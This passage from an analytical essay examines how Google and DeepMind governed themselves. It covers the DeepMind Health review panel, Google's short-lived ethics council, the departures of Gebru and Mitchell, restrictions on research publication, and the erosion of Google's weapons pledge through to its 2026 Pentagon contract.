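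The panel also commissioned a legal opinion on the Royal Free data from Peter Wainman, a lawyer at the firm Mills & Reeve. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor and found no evidence that it had broken its contract or breached confidence. But he thought DeepMind had done too little to address the fear that Google would combine patients' records with its other data. Smaller findings were often just as useful. For example, ergonomics consultants found that clinicians couldn't use the app's screen in surgical gloves.

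The 2017 report came out in the same week as the regulator's ruling, and some readers thought it much too gentle. The privacy campaign group medConfidential accused the reviewers of avoiding criticism of DeepMind by not looking at what it had done wrong. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* questioned whether the reviewers understood the technology, after a press briefing at which Burbidge tried to explain it. The complaint that the report was too gentle has some merit, because the panel declined to comment further on the testing data after being advised that it was legally the hospital's responsibility. An ethics reviewer could still have asked whether DeepMind should have accepted 1.6 million records.

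DeepMind Health acted on much of the advice. It wrote in its reply, *Independent Reviewers* (2017), that the first year had "not been an easy ride". By the following summer it had published further hospital contracts, dealt with the security weaknesses or scheduled repairs, and expanded its work with patients so much that the reviewers called this its most radical transformation, though all these changes demanded fairly little of the company.

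The second report dealt with matters that would cost the company more. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) wrote 12 principles for health technology companies, and DeepMind Health agreed to let the panel judge it by them every year. It is unusual for a company to accept a standard written by outsiders in this way. Several principles went well beyond the law. For example, the company was to avoid "excessive profits" from the public sector and make its systems work with those of its competitors so that hospitals could switch suppliers.

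The reviewers asked how DeepMind Health intended to make money, and did not get a complete answer. They saw no sign that the company planned to sell data or use it for advertising, but it had not settled its business model, and they warned that people would suspect a hidden agenda. They also questioned a promise on its website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", because a breast-screening project was going to store its data on Google's cloud. The reviewers thought this was probably good for security, but that some people might think DeepMind was already breaking its promise.

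DeepMind Health had made promises that went further than the law required. The reviewers' most important question was what would happen to those promises if Alphabet gave different orders or a new chief executive arrived: "Could this all be ended?" They recommended that DeepMind Health find ways to make its public commitments hold after a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

They asked this in June 2018, during the secret talks about DeepMind's independence. Huppert later explained that the panel could see anything inside DeepMind Health except confidential patient data, but nobody could tell it about plans at the Alphabet level because its members had no confidentiality agreements. So although the panel had better formal access than any other outsiders in this history, it could not see the decisions that would determine its future.

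On 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They promised that hospitals would keep control of patient data, but did not mention the panel. News reports the same day said that DeepMind would wind up the panel. DeepMind said, as quoted in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*, that the panel had been a governance structure for a British entity, which was now becoming part of something global. That change might have meant the panel needed new members or a wider remit, but it was a poor reason for having no panel. According to Medical Device Network, when the transfer went through in September 2019, Google had no plans to set up a similar body or to publish its health service contracts as DeepMind had done.

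### Google's nine-day advisory council

Google's own attempt gave outsiders less power and was much more public. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members would meet four times that year to discuss difficult questions under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

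The members included the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, the diplomat William Burns, and Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who had fought over the text of the EU's AI guidelines. Two other members were Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove James from the council because of her views on LGBTQ people, immigrants and the environment, according to Johnson and Lichfield (2019), in *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one*. Another member resigned, and the drone executive's presence revived worries about military work, according to South China Morning Post's *Google scraps artificial intelligence ethics board*. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement and before the council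 had met, Google added a note to Walker's post saying that it was ending the council and "going back to the drawing board".

The public had some reason to expect more from the council than Google intended. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy, but it proves* (2019) described it as a new independent body that would review the company's AI practices. But Bryson's *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) insists that it was never an ethics board and never meant to have executive control. Its job was to criticise policies that Google had written. At the first meeting, members would have spent a full day testing a draft policy on face recognition, about a quarter of the total time Google expected from them.

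Bryson thought the collapse left everyone less safe, including the groups whose interests the protesters were defending, because Google would now keep a policy that no outsider had tested. This is plausible, since a day of hard questions from a privacy economist and an AI ethicist might well have improved the draft. Bryson wanted to ask whether it covered other ways of identifying and judging people, such as their posture or voice. But Google could still have ignored everything they said, and four meetings a year would have covered only a tiny part of its AI work.

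The protesters also had a reasonable objection to how the members were selected. Google picked all eight without giving anyone outside the company a say, then announced the finished list. Bryson reports that Google wanted forceful, critical members who differed from its own staff. Those criteria are sensible for finding weaknesses in a policy, but they do less to persuade employees or anyone else that the council speaks for the people the technology might harm.

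### Brin's objection to outside reviewers

Google co-founder Sergey Brin objected to outside oversight more generally, according to Mallaby's critical account of the health panel. Brin argued that outsiders have distorted incentives too. A reviewer whose reputation depends on looking independent might exaggerate problems, because reporting that everything is fine would not make them look courageous.

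The panel had critics at Google, but its reports were friendly to DeepMind Health and do not suggest that the reviewers were seeking public approval. In the summary lists of the 2017 report, the reviewers commended DeepMind Health for nine things and raised seven concerns, one of which was a set of "relatively minor" security weaknesses. They also published legal advice that largely cleared the company at a time when condemning it would have been easy and popular. In 2018 they praised the care that had gone into the app and said they did not believe DeepMind Health had a hidden agenda.

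Huppert attributes the panel's harsh image to journalists being used to sanitised corporate reports. He says they took each published criticism as a sign of larger problems left out, when the reviewers had included everything. Huppert chaired the panel and is defending it, but his explanation fits the text of the reports better than Brin's does.

Reviewers who wanted to stay on the panel probably had more reason to be polite to DeepMind than harsh. Suleyman had chosen the original members. In 2018 the reviewers accepted a fee of £6,157 a year each, because the unpaid workload had become too heavy, and agreed that DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision on new members. They also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. One member, Matthew Taylor, ran the RSA, the charity that worked with DeepMind on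 citizens' juries. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding.

Brin's general claim is still true, and Musk is a better example of it than the health panel. He could hardly judge DeepMind neutrally while preparing to fund its rival. The drone executive on Google's council would have had a similar conflict of interest if the members had discussed military contracts.

Brin's objection alone doesn't justify leaving decisions to insiders, because their incentives are distorted too, usually with much more money at stake. A review can also be set up so that the reviewers' motives matter less. The health panel made its members declare their interests and published the reports it had commissioned alongside its own conclusions, so a reader who distrusted Huppert could go straight to the list of security weaknesses. Brin's objection is much stronger against a body like the 2014 ethics board,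 because outsiders couldn't find out who its members were or read any evidence.

### Hassabis's case for a seat at the table

Hassabis spent years trying to get a formal governance structure and came to think that such structures matter less than he had supposed. According to Mallaby, he believes that trust between people and taking part in decisions do more for safety than a governance arrangement.

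The history gives this view some support. Google promised an ethics board in 2014, and it met once. The health panel had strong formal rights but lost them in a reorganisation. Even a board with full legal authority can be unable to use it, as when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days. Hassabis had no outside board to appeal to, but he ran one of the world's leading AI laboratories for more than a decade and could presumably influence Google's decisions in private conversations.

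But DeepMind's structures failed because Google or DeepMind could end each of them at will. The health panel improved the company's conduct for as long as it existed, and it did not collapse because its members argued or were ignored. Its record supports making such a body harder to abolish, perhaps by writing it into the hospitals' contracts, as much as it supports relying on trust.

An insider's say in a company's decisions also lasts only as long as the job. Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time before he stepped back in August 2026, according to an engineer quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google disputes that he has lost influence. It calls the chairmanship an expanded role and says that the laboratory will keep its research autonomy. It may, but the staff who spoke to Nolan were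 unsure whether Hassabis would have any real say over DeepMind's direction, and neither they nor anyone outside Google has a document they can check.

It is also hard to tell what the seat achieved while Hassabis held it. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, although Hassabis had once made a ban on military use a condition of selling his company. He may have been overruled, or he may have changed his mind, since he had publicly defended Google's decision the year before to drop its pledge against building AI for weapons. A formal board would at least have held a vote, and a member might have dissented or resigned. Influence through private trust leaves no such record, so outsiders can't check whether Hassabis is right about how much it achieves.

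Trust is also difficult to pass on. Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, will have to build his own understanding with Sundar Pichai, whatever Hassabis had established since the sale. The health panel raised this problem in 2018, when it asked how much a new chief executive could change what DeepMind Health had already agreed to.

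## Google's Ethical AI team and control over what company researchers publish

Unlike DeepMind's health reviewers, who could publish whatever they found, Google's researchers need the company's approval before they submit a paper. In late 2020 Google withdrew that approval from the leaders of its Ethical AI team, which studied bias and other harms in the kinds of systems Google builds. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, led the team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru was known for showing, with Joy Buolamwini, that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women. By the end of February 2021, neither Gebru nor Mitchell worked at Google.

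### The stochastic parrots paper

Gebru and Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and several others. It criticised the race to build ever larger language models. Google was already using one, BERT, in its search engine.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues began with the environmental harm of training language models. They cited an estimate that one especially energy-intensive training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. People who get little from English-language models, such as the residents of low-lying islands, would suffer much of the climate damage.

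They also argued that a bigger collection of internet text isn't necessarily more representative, because some people write far more of the internet than others. OpenAI had trained its GPT-2 model on pages that Reddit users linked to, and about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make this worse, because a filter that deletes every page containing a listed obscene word also deletes pages where gay people write about their own lives. The authors wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

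"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its most disputed claim, that a language model strings words together according to probabilities "without any reference to meaning". The paper warns that readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust the result too much. In 2017, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Later models can do much more than the parrot metaphor suggests, but the warning about misplaced trust still applies, since a very capable system can also write fluent text that is wrong.

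### Gebru's departure

Google approved the draft for submission in October 2020. In November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru said she was allowed to hear the objections read aloud but not to learn who had written them.

Gebru replied that she would remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and that otherwise she would settle on a leaving date after her holiday. She also emailed an internal list for women in Google's AI laboratory and their allies, telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because the documents changed nothing. On 2 December Google answered that it would not meet her conditions and accepted her resignation immediately. It added that her email to the list was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru announced that Google had fired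 her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff in a message that Google wanted two weeks to review a paper and that the authors had allowed one day for this one. He said reviewers then decided that the paper fell below Google's standard because it ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias.

Both sides agree on most of these events. Google was entitled to refuse the conditions, but Gebru had offered to discuss a leaving date and had not yet left, so "fired" seems more accurate than "resigned". Later retellings are often careless in Gebru's favor. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) write in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that Google fired her for refusing to retract published work. The paper was still unpublished, and they don't give Google's version.

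Dean's complaint about the research had some substance. In 2021 he and other Google researchers, with the computer scientist David Patterson as lead author, calculated that the procedure behind the 284-tonne estimate had emitted about 3.2 tonnes, which made the estimate almost 90 times too high. But the disputed paper had taken the estimate from an earlier published study, before anyone had published a correction. Reviewers who find such a mistake normally ask for a revision, and the conference's own reviewers accepted the paper.

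The complaint about timing is weaker. Gebru's supporters at Google published an analysis of the internal approval system and found that researchers submitted nearly half of all papers with a day's notice or less. If Google rarely enforced the two-week rule, managers could apply it only to papers they disliked.

### Mitchell's dismissal and the new centre under Marian Croak

Mitchell objected publicly to Gebru's treatment and searched her own work email for evidence of discrimination. In January 2021 Google locked her account and said she had sent thousands of files to outside accounts. On 19 February it dismissed her for breaking its code of conduct and security policies. It said the files included confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

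Both accounts can be true. A company may have good grounds to punish someone for copying colleagues' private data, even if that person was collecting evidence against the company. Outsiders never saw the files, so they couldn't judge whether Google would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for the same thing.

The day before, Google had put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI. The centre combined about ten teams, including Ethical AI, whose members said they learned of the change from the news. Croak described the field as polarised and hoped for a more diplomatic conversation. Samy Bengio, the manager who had backed Gebru, lost responsibility for the team and resigned that spring. Dean promised to simplify the publication process and to tie senior executives' performance reviews partly to diversity goals, but management kept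 final authority over papers.

Google faced a backlash, but none of it obliged the company to publish anything. Almost 2,700 of its employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, and the conference that published the paper suspended Google's sponsorship. Sundar Pichai apologised that her departure had led some staff to question their place at Google. Fortune (2021) reported that about 200 Google and Alphabet workers had just announced a union. An organisation that connects students from historically Black colleges with employers had also cancelled an agreement with Google after posts by another former employee.

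### The review of sensitive topics

In December 2020, three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google had added a further check on research that year. Scientists had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain subjects, including face analysis, the classification of people by race or politics, bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, and systems that recommend content.

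One paper Reuters described was about recommendation systems, which decide what a site such as YouTube shows next. A senior manager told the paper's authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The draft had warned that such systems could spread disinformation and contribute to political polarisation. The published version discussed promoting accurate information and diverse content, and left out the names of the Google researchers.

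Two months later Reuters obtained an email from Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher who had helped show that language models can memorise private text from their training data and repeat it. Carlini told colleagues that company lawyers had made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". The lawyers had also removed references to Google's technology and a finding about copyrighted text. Google denied trying to control the paper's tone and said its lawyers had corrected legal terms that the authors had used inaccurately.

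That explanation may well cover a word like "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it is hard to see how it covers "concerns". A company can fairly check papers for trade secrets and personal data, but edits like these affect how seriously readers take a problem, and readers cannot tell that anyone made them.

### DeepMind's publication rules since 2025

DeepMind promised in 2017 that its ethics unit would publish openly, and in 2021 it released a long list of the risks of language models. By April 2025 it was publishing less freely. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that vetting had become stricter and bureaucracy had increased (see also The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication. One scientist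 could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

Google's main reason for tightening its limits on publishing was competition. It had published the transformer architecture, and OpenAI had used it to build ChatGPT. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to advancing research and that the updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

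Companies also withhold research for security reasons. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that a paper on defences can teach an attacker how to get past them, and that foreign governments read the literature too. Safety research often makes a model more useful, so publishing it can help a rival. Some work stays unpublished because nobody wants to write it up.

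These are good reasons to withhold a method, at least for a time, but much less convincing reasons to withhold a finding about how a product behaves. According to the Financial Times, some staff said that DeepMind was reluctant to publish results showing Gemini as less capable or less safe than competitors such as GPT-4. Customers would want to know about such results, and publishing them needn't give a rival any technique to copy. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to the company replied that DeepMind does not block research on vulnerabilities and routinely publishes it after giving the affected developer time to respond.

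### Extinction risk and contracts that forbid criticism

A former member of DeepMind's communications staff said in September 2026 that the company had barred employees from publicly discussing the risk of human extinction from AI. The public record makes a complete ban implausible for recent years. In 2023, Demis Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making extinction risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2025, the company published a 145-page paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence that discussed the subject. The paper described the arrival of very powerful systems by 2030 as "plausible", according to Fortune (2025). Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that it would be irresponsible not to discuss it.

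The former employee could still be right about an earlier period, or about staff too junior to speak for the company. An executive takes little risk by choosing to mention extinction in an interview, but an engineer who thinks a particular model is dangerous may risk more by saying so.

In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that many DeepMind employees had signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company even after they leave. Some staff petitioned managers to drop the clause, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google told the Post that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the agreement against former employees. It has removed the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones.

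*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the agreement, and that some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. One said that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". British law already voids contract terms that would stop a worker from making certain disclosures in the public interest, but a worker would have to be fairly brave to test whether a general warning about AI qualifies.

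Competition and security can't justify the non-disparagement clause, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement already protects secrets. The clause adds only a ban on criticism that reveals no secrets. If Google doesn't intend to use it, the company could easily release everyone from it in writing.

### What the companies publish

Companies still publish a lot of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out the papers on safety and reliability. They then adjusted the counts for authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

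On this basis the companies produced 255 safety and reliability papers out of 1,527 generative AI papers, or 16.7 percent, and the universities 438 out of 3,578, or 12.2 percent. The table that gives the safety counts also lists 1,272 corporate and 3,140 academic papers as "All Generative AI", but the paper's other totals confirm that these figures leave out the safety papers. Using them as the totals would overstate the shares, at 20 and 14 percent.

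So a corporate paper was more likely to be about safety than an academic one. The picture changes when Strauss and colleagues search the same collection for particular risks and settings:

| Subject | Corporate papers | Academic papers | Academic papers per corporate paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 | 2.3 |
| Safety and reliability | 255 | 438 | 1.7 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 28 | 1.2 |
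| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 6.6 |

Companies did relatively well on accuracy and badly on misinformation. This fits the hypothetical launch decision, since customers notice when a chatbot makes up a fact, but misinformation mostly hurts people who aren't paying for the product. The copyright numbers are too small to support any conclusion.

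Companies can have the higher share and still leave large gaps because "safety" is a broad label. It includes alignment work, much of which also makes the model sell better. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 technical safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about getting more from human feedback, a technique that began as safety research and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. Another 19 were about what happens inside a model. None were about the safety of many AI systems interacting or about controlling a model that may be working against its developer.

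Most of this research takes place before a product reaches the public. To find out whether a chatbot makes lonely users more dependent over six months, a researcher needs usage records, which the company holds. Strauss and colleagues found no papers in their sample on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, and only four on the filtering and moderation companies rely on daily. They argue that the firms with the best data have the least reason to study harm publicly, since the results could be used against them in court. They propose giving approved researchers secure access to usage records and giving companies that cooperate some protection from liability.

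The counts are less precise than they appear. Google DeepMind, including the rest of Google, accounts for 969 of the 1,527 corporate papers, so the corporate figures mostly describe one company. The researchers searched only titles and abstracts for the risk areas, so they would have missed a paper on manipulation that used none of their keywords there. They also left out the system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models, which contain much of those companies' testing. Each paper counts equally, regardless of its influence, and the dataset lacks OpenAI's main 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, which had 13,000 citations.

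Strauss and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which they connect to the restrictions that the Financial Times described. The restrictions may explain the fall, but Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published less, and they had no product like Gemini to protect. So part of the fall could come from the database.

### Industry money and the work that gets cited

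Companies also influence research they don't carry out. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10 percent listed company funding. Those papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with none.

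Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations, but this does not show that funding causes citations. Companies can choose researchers who are already successful, and they fund software and datasets that everybody then has to cite. Gnewuch and Ruas also say that funding accounts for 13.3 percent of the variation, but the usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2 percent.

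Their most striking comparison, that 12 percent of industry-funded papers had high impact against 4 percent of those with other funding, is also misleading. They took each group's h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each, and divided it by the number of papers. A smaller group tends to have a lower h-index, and so a lower threshold for high impact. An industry-funded paper needed 570 citations, the h-index of its group, while other papers needed 893.

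They also describe industry-funded research as insular because it cites other industry-funded papers slightly more than average. By the same measure, though, the other two groups are even more insular.

Selection is the better reason to worry about funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how an industry can distort a field without corrupting anyone. It finds honest scientists whose approach suits it and funds their work without interfering. Those scientists then publish more, get promoted and train students. Coca-Cola paid for research on exercise and obesity, which was real science but drew attention away from sugar. Meta has funded or assisted studies of how to nudge users to share less misinformation, which focus attention on users' behaviour rather than the design of the feed.

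### Safety research overtakes ethics research

The kind of work Gebru's team did has also lost ground to safety research across the field. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Because the conferences also grew, the number of safety papers rose from roughly 35 a year to about 1,290. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

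Some of this contrast follows from the definitions. Silva counted a paper as ethics if it was mainly about harm to people and groups, and as safety if it was mainly about misalignment, misuse or catastrophe in highly capable systems. Each paper could belong to only one class, so a study of racial bias would nearly always be classed as ethics. The rise in safety papers is harder to explain by the definitions. But the count includes papers from universities as well as companies, and it doesn't show that any company caused the rise.

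Whether the change is bad depends on which risks are more serious, and that is disputed. Silva argues that talk of existential threats has drawn attention away from harms that people, particularly Black people, already suffer. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, thinks the danger that machines will surpass and replace us is more serious than the danger that they will discriminate. If Hinton is right, the field was badly unprepared in 2020, when 0.5 percent of its papers were about safety. Even then, research on the two dangers need not compete for the same 6 percent of papers, since most AI papers address neither.

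### Results that never appear

All these counts miss the results that companies withhold, because those results never appear in the literature. Suppose a company studies 40 features of its chatbot and finds that 20 are harmless and 20 cause harm. It publishes 18 of the reassuring results and 6 of the troubling ones. A reader would find 24 papers, a quarter of which report harm, although half of the features studied cause harm. Rechecking the papers would not reveal the problem, because each one is honest and accurate.

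Just knowing that there had been 40 studies would help the reader a lot. A reader who suspected the company's motives could then guess that most of the 16 missing studies were bad news, as 14 are in this example. Medicine partly addresses this problem by having researchers register clinical trials before they start. AI companies have no comparable duty to list their internal studies.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues give a real case in which it matters how many studies went unpublished. Facebook employees published a study showing that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts at once. Facebook had been fighting hate speech for years and had presumably tried other things, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published study of an attempt that failed. The ban also came during a peak in hate speech across many platforms, and that peak might have passed anyway.

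A company can also choose a standard of proof that suits it. Meta researchers looking for benefits to well-being accepted results with up to a 10 percent probability of arising by chance if there was no real effect. Studies of Facebook's influence on the 2020 American election used a stricter test that corrected for the number of questions asked. In one of them, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. The probability was 1.5 percent before correction and 7.6 percent after, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant. The correction was good practice, but the much more lenient standard used in the search for benefits was a problem.

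Sometimes a company avoids collecting data that could lead to unwelcome findings. Four Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using its virtual reality headsets, and that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta answered that any deletions were meant to protect children's privacy. Economists who left OpenAI have made the milder complaint that it is reluctant to publish unwelcome findings.

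Outsiders know about such cases because somebody leaked documents or resigned, so it is nearly impossible to say how common they are. Delaney and colleagues tried to allow for unpublished work by asking what each company had an incentive to study, but an incentive is only a reason to expect research, not evidence of what it found. *Stochastic Parrots* was published because Bender and one of the other authors worked at the University of Washington, where Google could not tell them what to publish. The paper appeared in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it and Mitchell's thinly disguised as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", while other Google authors left theirs off.

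## Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's contract limits under Pentagon pressure

Google's rule against building AI for weapons lasted from 2018 to February 2025. Outsiders can follow its history more closely than that of most company-set standards, because Google announced both the rule and its removal, and gave a review office the job of applying it. A year later, the United States government demanded that its AI suppliers allow every lawful military use of their models. Google agreed. Anthropic, which had two comparable limits in its contracts, refused, and the Pentagon began removing Anthropic's models.

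### The 2014 promise and the 2018 list

The oldest version of the rule was the broadest. Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, quotes Demis Hassabis in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* as saying that the 2014 sale agreement kept all DeepMind technology away from "military or intelligence purposes". Google has not published the agreement, so outsiders don't know who could waive the condition or whether it expired.

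Google's weapons pledge grew out of a 2018 employee protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software that analysed drone footage. Google decided to give up the work, then published its AI Principles, which included a section headed "Applications we will not pursue". There it promised not to build AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology whose purpose went against international law and human rights.

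This left room for plenty of military business, such as payroll software and translation tools, whose main purpose is not to injure people. A program that picks people for a drone to strike does have that purpose. General-purpose models such as Gemini are harder to classify, because a customer can build a harmless model into a targeting system. The word "implementation" seems to cover such a system, but Google could refuse that use only if it knew about it.

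The rule had some effect. Later in 2018 Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications it needed. Responsible Innovation, Google's review office for the principles, carried out more than 500 reviews in one year, but that total doesn't show how many projects the reviewers stopped.

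The same year, DeepMind signed a separate pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, Google's Jeff Dean and about 5,200 other people also signed. The signatories wrote that they were holding themselves to this standard because strong laws did not yet exist, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept to it.

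### What Google removed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new AI Principles, which no longer excluded weapons or surveillance. In a later interview, reproduced in Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Hassabis said that a project's benefits must still "substantially outweigh the risk of harm" and that Google must respect international law and human rights.

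Suppose a defence ministry wants software that chooses people for drones to attack. Under Google's 2018 list of exclusions, a reviewer could decide the case from the software's purpose alone. Under the 2025 principles, the reviewer has to estimate how much the software might deter an invasion or reduce civilian deaths, and weigh that against the harm it might do. An executive who wants the contract can always argue for a higher estimate of the benefits.

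Hassabis said in the interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies that this can't be true, because Hassabis had just helped remove the principles' prohibitions. Hassabis is partly right, because the 2018 text already contained a test of whether benefits substantially outweighed risks and already mentioned human rights. But in 2018 Google applied that test alongside two flat prohibitions, which the revised principles no longer included.

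His reasons for the change deserve more respect than his description of it. He said that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that Google therefore needed to work with governments. He has also argued, in Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, that people who set firm limits years in advance will probably set them in the wrong places. The worry is fair for a rule from 2018, when Google had no product like Gemini, but it is a better argument for revising the rule than for dropping it. Google could have replaced the broad exclusion with a narrower one, perhaps allowing missile defence but not automated attacks on people.

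Geoffrey Hinton speculated that Google feared ill-treatment by the Trump administration if it wouldn't make weapons, but he stressed that he had no inside information. Google revised its pledge 15 days after the president's inauguration, which fits his guess but doesn't prove it.

### The contract for any lawful purpose

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Contractors had 180 days to accept. In late April the press reported that Google had signed a classified agreement letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Google never announced the agreement to its staff, according to Turner, who heard about it on a messaging app.

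The press quoted a clause of Google's contract with the Pentagon about two uses of AI, mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons, when either lacks appropriate human oversight and control. In it the parties agree that Google's system is "not intended for" these uses and "should not" serve them. Contracts normally create duties with words such as "shall not" or "must not". "Should not" usually expresses a hope or an expectation, and "not intended for" describes a product's purpose. If the Pentagon ignored the clause, Google would struggle to show that it had broken a promise.

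Other terms in the contract weaken the clause further. Google agreed that it has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Even if Google persuaded a judge that "should" meant "must", the Pentagon could answer that its use was lawful and that Google had given up any right to block it. Google also agreed to help adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks.

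The condition about human oversight is also vague. If Gemini recommended 400 targets in an hour and one officer approved them all, spending nine seconds on each, the Pentagon could call this appropriate oversight. A binding clause would at least let Google argue in court that nobody can judge a strike in nine seconds, but this one leaves the decision to the Pentagon.

The successive versions covered less and less:

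| Year | Text | Weapons | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DeepMind sale condition | No military use of DeepMind's technology | No intelligence use either |
| 2018 | Google's AI Principles | No AI for weapons mainly meant to injure people | None that violates accepted international norms |
| 2025 | Revised AI Principles | No specific exclusion; benefits must substantially outweigh risks | The same general test |
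| 2026 | Pentagon contract | "Should not" serve autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | "Should not" serve domestic mass surveillance without such oversight |

Google's managers told staff that giving the Pentagon access to commercial models on "industry-standard" terms was a responsible way to support national security. Turner suspects that the models will run on government computers with no connection to Google, where the company could not see how they were used. His guess is plausible, since a commander is unlikely to send classified plans to a company's ordinary servers.

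### Turner's framework and where it stopped

Turner had spent the previous three months trying to prevent such a contract. In January, after federal immigration officers shot and killed two people, he began by asking Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon started pressing AI companies for unrestricted use, he turned his attention to military contracts and used his vacation days to write a 25-page proposal that Google could offer as an alternative.

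He later published a version that any company could adopt, titled *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. Its first standard requires human control over each decision to use force. An identifiable person must form an independent judgment about the target and the risk to bystanders. A system fails this test if it makes recommendations too quickly for anyone to evaluate them, as would be the case for the officer with nine seconds per target. The standard exempts defences against incoming missiles and ordinary work such as logistics.

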